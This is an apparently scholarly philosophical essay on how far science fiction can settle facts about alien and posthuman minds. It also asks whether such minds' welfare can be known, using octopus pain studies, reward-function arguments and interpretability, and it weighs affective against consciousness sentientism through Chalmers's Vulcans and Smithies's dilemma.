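Mahtani argues in *Imaginative Resistance Without Conflict* that readers can resist an author's moral claim even when it doesn't contradict what they already believe. In her example, a character called Lucy does something morally ambiguous. If the author announces that Lucy was right, readers resist, though they hadn't concluded that she was wrong. Most people have no settled view about what a posthuman mind is worth, so they might resist an author's verdict on that too. They may reasonably feel that the author has no special expertise on the question.

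Science fiction makes it harder to predict whether readers will accept an author's moral verdict. Liao (2016) argues in *Imaginative Resistance, Narrative Engagement, Genre* that genre conventions can free our imagination from real-world norms, and science fiction has long suspended the laws of physics. But many people read it partly to think about real futures. If Gendler is right that we resist when we suspect we are supposed to apply a story's verdict to the real world, readers may be more guarded about praise for posthumans than about praise for Zeus.

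### Intelligent, but experiencing nothing

In Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight* (2006), a human crew meets scramblers, many-armed aliens that live in a vast vessel at the edge of the solar system. The vessel talks to the crew in fluent English, but the crew's linguist concludes that it doesn't understand anything being said. One scrambler avoids being seen by working out when human eyes are jumping from one point to another and moving only in those instants. The crew eventually decide that scramblers are far more intelligent than humans and have no conscious experience at all.

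Weatherson includes claims about mental states among those that can provoke resistance, so "It is intelligent but experiences nothing" may be harder for an author to stipulate than "the ship has three decks," even though it isn't a moral verdict. His principle explains why the claim is hard to classify. If experience is just a matter of processing information in the right way, then consciousness is a higher-level fact, and Watts can't remove it from a creature that processes information that way, just as he can't turn a knife into a television. If the physical facts don't guarantee experience, he can leave it out. So how much authority Watts has over the scramblers depends on the same disputed theory of consciousness that we needed for the Vile Offspring. The experiments by Liao and colleagues don't help here, because they tested only moral claims.

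In "The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies" (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that philosophical zombies, creatures that behave exactly like humans but have no experience, seem easy to imagine only because we imagine them badly. He thought that people who claim to imagine a zombie always underestimate the task and end up imagining something that breaks their own definition. They picture a blank stare, for instance, when a real zombie would laugh at jokes, worry about its health and insist that it was conscious. Dennett compared this to imagining that someone has lost their health while every organ and bodily function keeps working perfectly, even though health is nothing more than those things working well.

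David Chalmers defended the idea of zombies in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), arguing that people who call a description incoherent should be able to say where the contradiction is, and that nobody has found one in the description of a zombie. The comparison with health is also doubtful. Being healthy plausibly just means that one's body works properly, but it is much less obvious that being in pain just means having a brain that does certain things. Dennett would answer that this only seems less obvious because we haven't thought hard enough about everything a brain does. Neither of them can settle this by stipulation, because they disagree about whether the stipulation makes sense.

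Scramblers are an easier case than zombies because they don't act like humans, and Watts's characters think the aliens lack any sense of self. Dennett held that simple creatures can do clever things without understanding what they are doing, so he could accept a clever alien that wasn't conscious. He might still doubt that anything could outwit a trained crew without keeping track of its own thoughts and plans, and if it did keep track of them, he would ask what more there was to consciousness. Whether such tracking is necessary is partly a question about how minds work, and Watts can't answer it just by writing a scene in which a scrambler succeeds.

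### Narrators who lie and authors who explain

Readers also have to decide whether the author has really stipulated anything. The narrator of *Blindsight*, Siri Keeton, reports for a living on experts whose work he doesn't understand, and he gets the verdict on the scramblers from his crewmates. The problem is bigger in *Accelerando* because its narrator, Aineko, is a manipulator.

In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, Lewis (1983) discusses a song whose singer plays a stockman called Ugly Dave. Dave claims to be the best at riding, whipping, branding and shearing, and finally at everything. The singer is pretending to be a man who tells boastful lies, rather than one who tells the truth, so there is a fiction inside the fiction. Dave is the best at everything in his story, but in the song he only claims to be. Lewis admits he can't explain how pretending to pretend differs from simply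 pretending.

If Stross was pretending to be a lying Aineko, then the solar system's "rising to consciousness" may be true only in Aineko's story. But distrusting the bulletins gives us no reason to believe that there are no rich minds around the sun. Lewis notes that for his purposes it is enough that it isn't true in the song that Dave is telling the truth, and we can say the same about Aineko. Aineko's boasts are much harder to spot than Dave's, because Dave's listeners know roughly how good a stockman can be, while nobody knows what the Vile Offspring are likely to be like.

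Twenty years after the book came out, Stross told readers not to trust Aineko. Whether we have to listen to him depends on what makes things true in a story. According to Stock's "extreme intentionalism", a story contains exactly what its author intended readers to imagine. On this view, Stross's later statement is evidence of what he intended when he wrote the book, but not proof, because authors can misremember. The critics W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley took the opposite view in 1946. They imagined someone writing to T. S. Eliot to ask whether a line in one of his poems alluded to John Donne, and said that his answer would have nothing to do with the poem.

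Lewis's account falls somewhere in between. He identifies a story with a particular act of storytelling, and Stross's 2025 forum comment was not part of the act that produced *Accelerando*. But he also came to think of fiction as a game of make-believe in which audiences combine what they learn from several stories, as when we know from many tales that dragons breathe fire. Readers could therefore treat the comment as another instalment of *Accelerando*. Those who do should say that they are discussing the novel plus the comment, because someone who has read only the novel may reasonably reach different conclusions about its minds.

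Even an author with complete authority over a story couldn't settle what minds like those in it would be worth in real life, which is the question most readers care about. Stock accepts that if an author writes that Giselda did the right thing and intends readers to imagine it, then it is true in the story. She thinks we resist because we are also being invited to believe something about real life, and we already believe the opposite. If she is right, Stross could have made it true in *Accelerando* that the Vile Offspring were worth more than humanity, but we would still have to decide whether such beings would be worth more if they existed.

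### What a story can show

Philosophers' thought experiments work in much the same way. Someone who asks us to consider a Vulcan, which is conscious but feels nothing pleasant or unpleasant, is telling a very short story, and Lewis says that a philosophical example is a concise bit of fiction. The main difference is that the philosopher usually stipulates the facts and asks the reader for the verdict, while a novelist may try to supply both.

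A longer story can show that something is possible in a way that a short one can't. Lewis finds it hard to tell whether there could be a dignified beggar. If there could, he thinks an author could prove it by writing a sufficiently detailed story about one. *Blindsight* might do the same for intelligence without experience. Watts works out how such creatures might talk, fight and respond to humans, which gives readers many places to look for a contradiction. He also works out what their existence would imply, for example that fluent conversation is no evidence that the speaker experiences anything.

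But this kind of proof can go wrong. Lewis warns that the parts of an inconsistent story may each make sense without fitting together, so readers come away believing in a possibility that doesn't exist. He thinks Isaac Asimov's *The End of Eternity* changes its conception of time travel partway through. *Blindsight* might have a similar flaw if doing everything the scramblers do requires experiencing something. Readers might not notice, because Watts can describe scramblers without having to build one.

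In Lewis's view, stories can also teach us about the actual world. Readers can learn about a subject from a story if the author is well informed and shares an understanding with them that the story won't depart from what the author believes about that subject. A story can also draw attention to evidence that readers already have. Someone who has met many people may recognize a character type from a novel and realize that it is common. No one has met a posthuman, so Stross had no special knowledge of them to pass on, and readers have no experience of them for *Accelerando* to draw on.

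A story tells us very little about how likely its minds are. In a 2007 essay on "generalization from fictional evidence", Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people discussing AI bring up films such as *The Terminator* as if they had actually happened. A forecaster can say that each detail is only somewhat probable, but a novelist has to pick one version of events and tell it as fact, and chooses details for reasons unrelated to probability. *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story* recommends Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* as a source of intuitions about an AI-accelerated world, and suggests it helps that Stross wasn't trying to achieve a political outcome. But it also warns that he was trying to tell a good story that humans could understand, which is a bias of its own. Even a likely future would be hard to write a novel about if its most important minds were incomprehensible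 to us.

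## Can we tell whether an alien mind's life goes well or badly?

If we met an incomprehensible mind outside a novel, no author could tell us what it felt, so we would have to find out from the mind itself. Nagel's argument about bats is narrower than a proof that this is impossible, though many people read it as one. He starts from the premise that bats have experiences, and he chose them over wasps and flounders because people are more confident about other mammals. He argues that we can imagine those experiences only by altering our own, which can't get us to sonar, so we can form only a schematic idea of what it is like. It is also hard to see how science could capture such an experience. Scientific descriptions leave out any particular creature's point of view, which is why Martians without eyes could still understand lightning, but an experience exists only from a point of view.

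Schneider thinks we have the same trouble imagining extraterrestrials. Because we rely on our own species' senses and habits of thought, we either make them too human or fail to imagine them at all.

None of this rules out knowing whether an experience is good or bad. People born unable to feel pain can't imagine what a burn feels like, but they know that burns are bad for other people, who scream, pull away and complain afterwards. We might learn in the same way that something is bad for a bat. The comparison isn't perfect, because people who can't feel pain have usually felt sick or sad, so they already know what an unpleasant experience is like. We would have to assume that the alien's bad experiences are bad in roughly the same sense as ours.

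Nagel himself left some room for this at the end of the essay, where he proposed an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences to beings who can't have them. Someone blind from birth, for example, could learn something about what seeing is like. He expected it to capture the structure of an experience better than its other aspects. Valence might be part of that structure, since we can say how unpleasant an experience is without saying much else about it.

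### If the mind could talk

The simplest method would be to ask. But Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." The remark follows a passage about a traveller who masters the language of a country with entirely strange traditions and still can't understand its people. So perhaps we could translate the lion's sentences without sharing enough of its life to see why it said them or which were complaints.

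Dennett replied in *Kinds of Minds* (1996) that we would understand a talking lion well enough, but that it would tell us little about ordinary lions, because its mind would be so different from theirs. The same problem would arise if we interviewed a Matrioshka brain, the swarm of computers around a star that we imagined earlier. If the swarm built a small English-speaking module to answer our messages, we could talk to the module for years without learning whether life was going well or badly for the rest of the swarm.

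Donald Davidson's view seems to conflict with Wittgenstein's. Suppose we try to interpret a stranger's speech without a dictionary. A rabbit runs past and she says a word. We can guess that the word means "rabbit" only if we assume that she saw the rabbit and is telling the truth about it. We need to know what she believes to work out what she means, and vice versa. We can start only by supposing that most of her beliefs are true by our own standards, which philosophers call the principle of charity. If no interpretation makes her mostly right and mostly consistent, then according to Davidson's "Radical Interpretation" (1973) we have no reason to think that she has beliefs or is saying anything. On this view, a lion that nobody could interpret would only be making noises.

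If Davidson is right, we needn't worry about minds that are completely beyond interpretation, because nothing could give us grounds for calling them minds.

This is more convincing about beliefs than about feelings. Nobody can interpret a newborn baby as having a large set of mostly true beliefs, and Davidson denied that creatures without language have beliefs at all. But when a baby screams as a nurse pricks its heel, we have excellent reason to think something is going badly for it.

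Having no reason to call something a mind also doesn't show that it isn't one. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel imagined people whose mental age is permanently nine, so they can't understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. If nobody else existed, one of them might conclude that it made no sense to talk of truths beyond their understanding, and he would be wrong. We could be in the same position relative to more capable minds. Davidson could answer that nine-year-olds understand most of what adults say, so the example doesn't involve a total failure of interpretation. That seems fair, but it doesn't guarantee that we could at least partly interpret every mind.

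We can also have evidence of a mind before we can translate what it communicates. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that sperm-whale calls have a context-dependent structure that combines elements such as rhythm and tempo, although much of what the calls communicate is still unknown. Whales also answer each other, which crystals don't do, so we can reply to Davidson if he objects that structure isn't speech because crystals have it too.

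Davidson is right, at least in practice, that we can't begin to interpret the swarm unless we can connect something it does with something it might perceive, want or avoid. Without that connection, any claim about its happiness is a guess. Even interpretation may not be enough, because we might work out exactly what a machine wants without learning whether it enjoys getting it.

### What an octopus can tell us without talking

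We can learn about a creature's feelings from how it behaves, what it will give up to get or avoid something, how it is built and what it is related to. Octopuses are a good test of these methods because they can't talk and are very distantly related to us.

In 2021 the neurobiologist Robyn Crook let small octopuses explore a tank with several chambers and noted which chamber each one preferred. She then injected dilute acetic acid into one arm and kept the animal in its preferred chamber. Afterwards the octopuses avoided that chamber, while those injected with salt water did not. When she numbed the injured arm with a local anaesthetic and kept the animal in a different chamber, it came to prefer that chamber. Uninjured octopuses given the anaesthetic did not develop this preference. The injured octopuses also scraped at the injection site with their beaks.

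Avoiding a place later, or seeking one out, is much better evidence than flinching. A severed octopus arm will pull away from a pinch with no brain attached, but a reflex in the arm can't explain where the whole animal later chooses to go.

Trade-offs are informative for the same reason. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel (2009) gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were more likely to abandon their shell if it was a kind they liked less. In a later experiment by Elwood and Barry Magee, crabs were less likely to leave their shells when the water smelled of a predator. If a shock simply triggered an exit, neither the shell nor the smell should have mattered. The crabs seem to weigh the shock against other things, much as we hold on to a hot dish until we reach the table.

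An octopus has about 500 million neurons, more than half of them in its arms, and nothing that closely matches the parts of the human brain involved in pain. But Crook found that the acid caused prolonged activity in the nerves between the injured arm and the brain, and that the anaesthetic stopped it. So signals from the injury reach the brain, although we can't tell from this what happens to them there. In a 2021 review for the British government, Jonathan Birch and colleagues judged the overall evidence for octopus sentience to be very strong, and Parliament extended its animal sentience law to octopuses the following year.

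Shared ancestry makes evidence from brains and behavior more trustworthy. A commenter on *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, argued that stimulating certain parts of a rat's brain is probably pleasant for the rat, because its brain activity resembles a happy human's and it acts as if it wants more. The commenter added that wanting and pleasure are probably connected in rats as they are in us, since these parts of their brains probably work like ours. We can expect this similarity because rats are fellow mammals.

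Even in rats, how hard an animal works for something is a less reliable sign of enjoyment than it looks. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine will starve beside a full bowl of food, but still lick their lips normally when someone puts sugar on their tongues. They seem to like the sugar without wanting it. Rats may also want something without liking it, so a rat that keeps pressing a lever for more stimulation may not be enjoying it much.

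An octopus shares less with us than a rat does, but its nerves work enough like ours that Crook could block them with a human anaesthetic. Nobody knows what would count as an anaesthetic for a Matrioshka brain.

The swarm has no ancestry or nervous system in common with us, so we would have to rely on its behaviour, which would be hard to read. We recognise when an octopus is tending a wound because we tend our own. If the swarm sends its signals around a broken computer, it could be nursing an injury or doing routine maintenance. Trade-offs are the most useful evidence left, because we can describe them without mentioning bodies. We could measure how much computing power the swarm gives up to prevent different events, and so learn how it ranks them. We still wouldn't know whether it feels anything when its priorities are met.

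Comparing a mind's structure with ours can fail to show how its life is going, even if the mind was copied from human brains. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that scans the brains of thousands of volunteers, averages the results and runs them on a computer as a single person called Emma. The company could watch for brain states that mean pain in humans and prevent them. But Emma spends much of her training in states far outside the normal human range, where human neuroscience might be of little help. Bradley and Saad also note that the company has an incentive to stop her from *appearing* to suffer, which is easier than making sure she doesn't suffer.

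### Sneezes and switches

One easy mistake with this kind of evidence is to assume that if a creature behaves as we do, whatever happens in us after the behavior must also happen in it.

Nate Soares, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, illustrates this with sneezing. Suppose that people silently say "I sneezed" to themselves after every sneeze, and that this inner remark is what matters morally. You do it, and all your friends report that they do it too. If you then see a dog sneeze, it would be a mistake to conclude that the dog also made the remark, even though dogs and humans sneeze for the same evolutionary reasons. The remark isn't needed to explain the sneeze, and whatever led humans to make it may never have happened to dogs. Soares grants that dogs might still say something to themselves in a dog language of thought, but to find out, we would need to know why humans do it.

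If suffering, like the silent remark, has no effect on anything, then a creature could flinch, cry out and guard a wound without suffering. But suffering does seem to affect what we do. It makes us remember where we got hurt and give up other things for relief. When octopuses also do these things, suffering is a possible cause. Soares's warning is therefore stronger for simple reflexes than for the behaviour Crook observed. It still applies to that behaviour, because evolution may have produced some other mechanism that makes an animal avoid a place.

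The other mistake is to think that a system is happy whenever it gets what it was built to get. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes, and engineers can build a machine that acts to raise its score. *Morally valuable post-human futures?* considers a "paperclipper", a machine that scores outcomes by the number of paperclips in them. If happiness were just a satisfied reward function, the paperclipper would be happy in a universe full of paperclips, and we ought to be pleased for it. The same reasoning would apply to an electrical switch with two positions labelled "pleasure" and "pain". Yet hardly anyone would think it urgent to flip the switch to "pleasure", and swapping the labels would leave the switch itself unchanged.

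The example shows that naming a machine's parts after feelings doesn't give it feelings, but some machine with a reward function might still have them. A single neuron isn't happy either, but many neurons in the right arrangement can be. The essayist's own solution is to value other beings' experiences to the extent that they resemble human ones. This gives little weight to the switch, but also to any mind whose good experiences are very unlike ours.

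Even if we knew that a reward-driven machine felt something, we might not be able to tell from its behaviour whether the feeling was good or bad. Suppose it receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, forever, and acts so as to maximize

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Now add the same amount c to every reward. The total goes up by c/(1 − γ) whatever the machine does, so the best course of action is still the best. A machine whose rewards range from −10 to 0 will therefore behave exactly like one whose rewards range from 0 to 10. If negative rewards were pains and positive ones were pleasures, the first machine would never have a good moment and the second would never have a bad one, but they would look the same from outside.

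They would behave differently if they could stop for good and receive zero from then on. The machine with negative rewards would generally stop, and the other would not. So it would be useful to know whether the swarm could shut itself down and chooses not to. This would still be weak evidence, because evolution gave animals a strong drive to stay alive even when their lives are miserable, and the swarm's builders may have given it a similar drive.

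### Harms and benefits we can't imagine

So far we have looked for alien versions of pain and pleasure. An alien mind's life may also go badly in ways that have no human equivalent.

Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs that Emma's makers are liable to commit while trying to make her safe and useful, including deceiving her, brainwashing her, confining her and deleting copies of her. We would recognize all of these as wrongs if a company did them to a human. But Emma differs from humans, and millions of subjective years of unusual training have shaped her mind. She might be immune to some things that harm us and vulnerable to what Bradley and Saad call "alien harms", which we can neither undergo nor imagine undergoing. They argue that since we can make sense of bats having sensations radically unlike ours, we can also make sense of beings that suffer in ways we can't. The company would therefore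 have to answer for the ten wrongs and also show that it wasn't inflicting any alien harms.

It is hard to give an example of an experience we can't imagine, but we can imagine creatures who lack one we know. A commenter under *Morally valuable post-human futures?* describes aliens who suffer as we do when they are cut or hit, but feel none of our distress when they burn or drown. These aliens would think a universe full of stabbings was a tragedy, but would see no reason to prevent fires. They wrongly assume that they already know every kind of experience worth preventing, and we may be making the same mistake.

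Bradley and Saad use "harm" for anything that damages a being's interests, so alien harms needn't be sensations. Some interests only make sense within a certain kind of life. An octopus, for example, lives mostly alone and presumably can't imagine being humiliated in front of others. Perhaps the swarm's parts can fail each other in some way that is as bad for them as humiliation is for us.

The same reasoning suggests that there are alien benefits, goods that we can neither enjoy nor imagine enjoying. Bradley and Saad mention these in a footnote and set them aside. This makes sense because they are asking whether Emma's makers wrong her, and they doubt that benefiting someone generally makes up for wronging her. But if we want to know how well Emma's life goes overall, we can't count the unknown harms and ignore the unknown benefits, and we can't tell which are larger. The possibility of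 both should make us less confident in judging her life either good or bad.

It might help to understand the concepts an alien mind uses, but some of those may be beyond us too. Pierucci and colleagues consider this possibility for large language models. They call the set of all distinctions a model represents and uses M, and the subset that humans can adequately relate to their own concepts H. The rest of M consists of "xeno-representations". They use a mathematical argument to show how many distinctions could be beyond our ability to describe. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so there are only as many descriptions as there are whole numbers. If a system can be in infinitely many states, there are far more ways to divide those states into two groups than there are descriptions, so most of these divisions have no description.

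This argument proves less than it seems to. As Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, a real network has a finite number of states. If it has N states, there are 2^N ways to divide them, and we could in principle describe each division by listing the states it includes, though the list might be too long to write out. The infinite version of the argument would apply equally well to a bowl of soup, which nobody thinks has concepts we lack. The important question is which divisions a model actually uses, and Pierucci and colleagues treat it as open and empirical. Their illustrations, such as a state halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, are hypothetical, and they don't report a confirmed case.

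They also suggest, more usefully, that researchers can identify an internal state without knowing what it represents, by finding a pattern that recurs in many situations, strengthening or suppressing it, and recording what changes. Suppose the swarm went to great lengths to avoid one such pattern, and the pattern didn't match pain, fear, boredom or anything else we have a word for. It would be a good candidate for an alien harm, and we could try not to cause it. But we still wouldn't know whether the swarm felt anything, because the pattern might be more like a warning light on a dashboard.

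### What to do when we can't tell

Sometimes we will have to decide how to treat a being before we know whether anything can go well or badly for it. *Moral Uncertainty and Our Relationships with Unknown Minds* (Danaher, 2023) discusses what to do when we are unsure whether a being has moral standing. We could make the mistake of treating it as if it has standing when it doesn't, or as if it doesn't when it does.

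Many philosophers think it is much worse to wrongly exclude a being from moral concern than to wrongly include it. If we exclude a being that matters, we may treat it cruelly for as long as it exists. Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors believed that newborns didn't feel pain as adults do. We seem to lose very little by including a being that doesn't matter, so when we are unsure whether a being matters, we should include it.

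One worry is that there is always some doubt. There may even be a tiny chance that rocks are conscious and that we hurt them by walking on them. Some philosophers reply that we should ignore tiny risks, but then we need to know which risks are small enough to ignore. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to assign less than a 1% chance to Emma having interests comparable to a human's, and that even 1% is enough for her makers to owe us a justification. We wouldn't let an airline impose a risk like that on its passengers. They also mention a lower threshold from Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who argue that we should give AI systems moral consideration if there is at least a one in 1,000 chance that they are conscious.

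These numbers are easier to defend for Emma, who has something like a human brain, than for the swarm. They can also be misleading when there are many similar minds. If there are a million copies of Emma and each has a 1% chance of mattering, the expected number that matter is 10,000. But the copies are alike, so there is probably a 1% chance that all of them matter, and otherwise none do.

Danaher doubts that wrongly including a being does as little harm as people think. Time, attention and money we spend on machines that feel nothing are no longer available for people who need them. He cites a study by Joshua Rottman and colleagues, who asked about 1,000 Americans to place family, strangers, animals, rainforests and others in circles of moral concern. About a third ranked animals and nature above marginalized or stigmatized humans. People who cared more about nature had the same total amount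 of concern as others but distributed it differently. Danaher tentatively concludes that with artificial beings it may be safer to risk including too few than too many, at least if including them would mean giving them something close to human standing. He thinks we could avoid many wrongful exclusions by not creating beings whose standing is in doubt.

One study can't support very much, as Danaher says. The participants weren't a representative sample, and the study didn't ask about artificial beings. Placing a rainforest on a diagram is also different from giving it money that would have gone to a homeless shelter. His conclusion doesn't easily apply to aliens either, because we can't avoid wronging the swarm by deciding not to build it. And how much we give up by including a being depends on what it needs from us. A billion digital people who wanted housing and votes could require a great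 deal, while the swarm seems to need only to be left alone.

Precaution has a further limit that matters more for judging how well a life goes. Giving a being the benefit of the doubt means treating its interests as real, but we still may not know what they are. Switching off the swarm would harm it if its life is good, but repairing it after a comet strike might harm it if its life is constant agony. Someone certain that the swarm matters could still have no idea whether to repair it or switch it off. In that case it seems best to avoid anything we can't undo, and to let the swarm's own choices guide us where we can make them out. If it spends a thousand years keeping comets away, we have some reason not to send one toward it, though the calculation with the two machines shows that it might do the same if it were miserable.

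## Must a mind have feelings to have moral standing?

A swarm might spend a thousand years keeping comets away without ever feeling good or bad about anything. It could see each comet coming, consciously work out how to deflect it and judge the work important, but it would have no suffering for us to relieve or happiness for us to protect. Could we still wrong it by switching it off?

Consciousness sentientism holds that a being has moral standing if and only if it is phenomenally conscious, so a conscious mind without feelings would have standing. Affective sentientism denies this, because it grants standing only to beings that can have experiences with valence, meaning experiences that feel good or bad, and to all such beings. This second view has a long history in arguments about animals. Jeremy Bentham asked in 1789, "Can they suffer?", and Peter Singer wrote in *Animal Liberation* (1975)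 that a being has no interests at all unless it can suffer or enjoy things.

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, uses the older labels "broad sentientism" and "narrow sentientism" for roughly these two views. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, says he used the same labels in early talks but dropped them because they were overused and opaque. Some writers use "sentience" for any experience and others only for the capacity for pleasure and pain, so two people can agree that all and only sentient beings matter and still disagree about whether the swarm does.

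### Chalmers's Vulcans

Chalmers thinks that affective sentientism is close to obviously false, mainly because of the philosophical Vulcan, a hypothetical being who is conscious but never feels anything pleasant or unpleasant. The name comes from *Star Trek*, although the Vulcans there do have emotions, which they have learned to control. A philosophical Vulcan would never lose her temper or order a dessert because it was delicious. But she could spend her life on a scientific problem, or on helping her neighbours, because she judged it important.

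Chalmers compares her with a zombie. If a runaway trolley had to hit either one conscious human or five zombies, he would save the human. He is much less sure about a choice between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of zombies. In practice he would kill the chicken, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance that zombies matter as much as chickens would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies over one chicken.

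His judgements about Vulcans are firmer. He thinks we shouldn't kill five Vulcans to save one human, and that it would be monstrous to kill even one to save an hour's drive. If it would be monstrous because of what we would be doing to the Vulcan herself, then she has moral standing. She has no capacity for affect, so standing doesn't require it. The argument is valid, since one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that only beings with feelings have standing. But the judgement may be wrong, or it may not be about standing.

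In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies also finds it intuitive that killing a Vulcan, who has no feelings, to save time on the way to work would be monstrous, but doubts that this shows the Vulcan has moral standing. Smithies argues that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a great painting for that reason, even though we can't wrong a painting. These things matter because of what they do for other beings. Chalmers replies that killing the Vulcan would be about as bad even if her death affected nobody else.

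This reply isn't enough by itself. People who think a Vermeer has value in an otherwise empty universe would think it bad to burn it there, though burning it would wrong nobody. The more important part of Chalmers's judgement is that a Vulcan matters about as much as a human and in much the same way. Hardly anyone thinks that about a painting, but affective sentientists don't think it about a Vulcan either, so Chalmers needs an argument that doesn't assume it.

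He asks us to imagine humans whose pleasures and pains are all extremely faint. If they matter as much as other people, it would be strange if losing the last trace of feeling made them not matter at all. If they matter much less, then real people with a narrow emotional range presumably matter less than excitable people, a conclusion he calls monstrous.

An affective sentientist can accept that the people with faint feelings matter fully, because things can still go well or badly from their point of view, and perhaps that is all standing requires. It does look odd that someone would lose all standing when the last faint feeling goes, but consciousness sentientists have to accept a similar jump between a being with one dim experience and a zombie, unless they give the dimmest minds only a little standing.

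### Smithies's dilemma

Smithies has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on trolley cases. He and Chalmers both think that zombies lack moral standing, though Chalmers is less certain. Smithies asks why zombies would lack it, and argues that any good explanation implies that Vulcans lack it too. He assumes that a being has standing if and only if it has welfare, so he looks for a reason why nothing can be good or bad for a zombie.

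Smithies rejects the view that consciousness itself is good for whoever has it, which would give every conscious being something to lose that zombies lack. He thinks this view confuses being valuable with being good *for* someone. If consciousness were a substantial benefit in itself, it could outweigh a mild enough pain, and a creature that felt only slight discomfort for its whole existence would have a good life. That seems wrong. He also would not prefer a future in which he experienced only a monotonous tune stuck in his head to permanent unconsciousness.

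Smithies also describes the Blob, an alien that drifts on the ocean floor and can't move itself. When it sees something red it may think "That is red", but it doesn't care whether red things are there or whether it goes on existing. We can't benefit the Blob by bringing it red objects, and he thinks we can't harm it by destroying it. Yet the Blob fits the definition of a Vulcan, because it is conscious but feels nothing pleasant or unpleasant.

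Basing moral standing on wanting things would not distinguish Vulcans from zombies. If wanting something just means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about, then both want things. If it takes more than that, we need to know what else it takes. Smithies argues that it takes a disposition to feel pleasure, which neither Vulcans nor zombies have.

His evidence is an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man is in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees that is off. He isn't after music or news, and he gets no pleasure from it. His behaviour isn't a reflex, because he wouldn't press the button if he believed that it would set off a bomb. Still, it is hard to see that he has any *reason* to turn on radios, or that it is good for him when one comes on. According to Smithies, he would have a reason if he felt pleasure at the thought of a radio playing. (This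 doesn't make all motivation selfish. Parents feel pleasure at the thought of their children doing well, but they can still act for the children's sake.)

The full argument has three premises:

1. Things can go well or badly for a being only if it has desires, or similar attitudes, that give it reasons to act.
2. These attitudes give it reasons only by disposing it to feel pleasure in the thought of what it wants.
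3. Neither zombies nor Vulcans can feel pleasure.

It follows that nothing can go well or badly for either of them. The first premise is a version of the resonance constraint. Peter Railton argued in 1986 that whatever is good for a person must be something they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. Otherwise, someone's life could be going wonderfully even if nothing in it meant anything to them.

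### Two ways to answer him

Chalmers disputes the second premise. He thinks the man with the radios has some reason to turn them on, though not a very good one. He thinks a Vulcan scientist is very different, because she believes her research is important and this belief gives her a reason to do it. Smithies objects that a belief about value can only pass on whatever reasons support it, so the reasons must come from somewhere else. Chalmers answers that the same objection would apply to mathematical beliefs. He suggests that some beliefs about value may need no further support, or may rest on intuition or support each other.

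This is a good reply to the premise, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma, because a zombie scientist could presumably hold the same belief about her research. Chalmers is willing to grant that zombies have desires of this kind. He holds that such desires are enough for moral standing only in a conscious creature, because only a conscious being finds anything meaningful. He calls this explanation speculative. Smithies had already objected that an earlier version of the idea assumes what it is supposed to explain. Smithies seems right that more needs to be said about why a belief should start to matter once it is conscious.

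*Sentientism and the Welfare Level View* (Van der Deijl, 2025) offers an explanation that would exclude zombies but not Vulcans. If there is something it is like to be a being, we can ask how good it is to be that being. For a Vulcan, the answer may be neither good nor bad, which is a welfare level of zero. For a zombie, the question has no answer, because a zombie has no welfare level at all, somewhat as a number has no temperature.

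To show that a being at zero can matter, he imagines Constanze, whose illness holds her experiential welfare at exactly zero. If a treatment would let her enjoy things again, we would wrong her by withholding it. He thinks the same would be true if she had been born with the illness. He also thinks that giving a Vulcan-like being the ability to enjoy its life is morally different from installing a module that makes an unconscious robot conscious and happy. The Vulcan-like being already exists, and it would be unfair to pass it over to create someone new.

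Constanze's case is convincing, but it may not show much about Vulcans. We want to treat her because of what she could later feel. If neither she nor a Vulcan could be treated, it is less obvious that anything would be at stake for them. Smithies could also say that the Blob has no welfare level.

Another of van der Deijl's cases is a harder problem for affective sentientism. El has to stay awake during surgery, so her doctors remove the parts of her brain that make experiences pleasant or unpleasant, and put them back unharmed afterwards. For an hour she can't feel good or bad about anything. If standing requires a working capacity for affect, she loses her standing for that hour, which is absurd. Affective sentientists could reply that the capacities she will get back also count. But then, van der Deijl argues, they may also have to grant standing to a frozen embryo, which has never been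 conscious but can develop into someone with feelings.

### Roelofs's middle position

In 2023, Luke Roelofs proposed a compromise called motivational sentientism, on which a being has moral standing if and only if it can have conscious states that present it with reasons to act. Pain is one such state, because it gives us a reason to make it stop. A Vulcan's conscious judgement that an experiment is worth finishing is another. Some prospect has to seem attractive, or some action has to seem called for, from the being's own point of view, so a state that merely causes movement isn't enough. A paralysed person in pain qualifies even though she can't move.

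In *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, Shepherd quotes an argument that moral standing requires phenomenal consciousness. According to the argument, a being has standing if and only if it has interests that matter morally, those interests must be able to motivate it, and the sort of motivation involved in having interests requires phenomenal consciousness. Roelofs adds that Vulcans seem to matter because we see them as agents like us, who strive for things and can ask for our empathy.

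Roelofs's view sensibly gives the Vulcan scientist moral standing. If she asks us not to unplug her equipment, we can see why, and her reason can become our reason to help. A different Vulcan might only perceive. It sees the colours of a sunset and hears waves, but nothing it experiences ever seems to it to call for a response. On Roelofs's view this Vulcan has no standing, and it is hard to say what we could do for its sake.

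Shepherd reaches a similar conclusion about an imagined piece of lab-grown brain tissue that resembles a visual cortex and has vivid, varied experiences when light reaches it. He thinks it has no more interests than a plant. More variety wouldn't obviously give it moral standing. If a single experience of slight brightness doesn't give a being standing, we need a reason to think that adding colours and sounds would.

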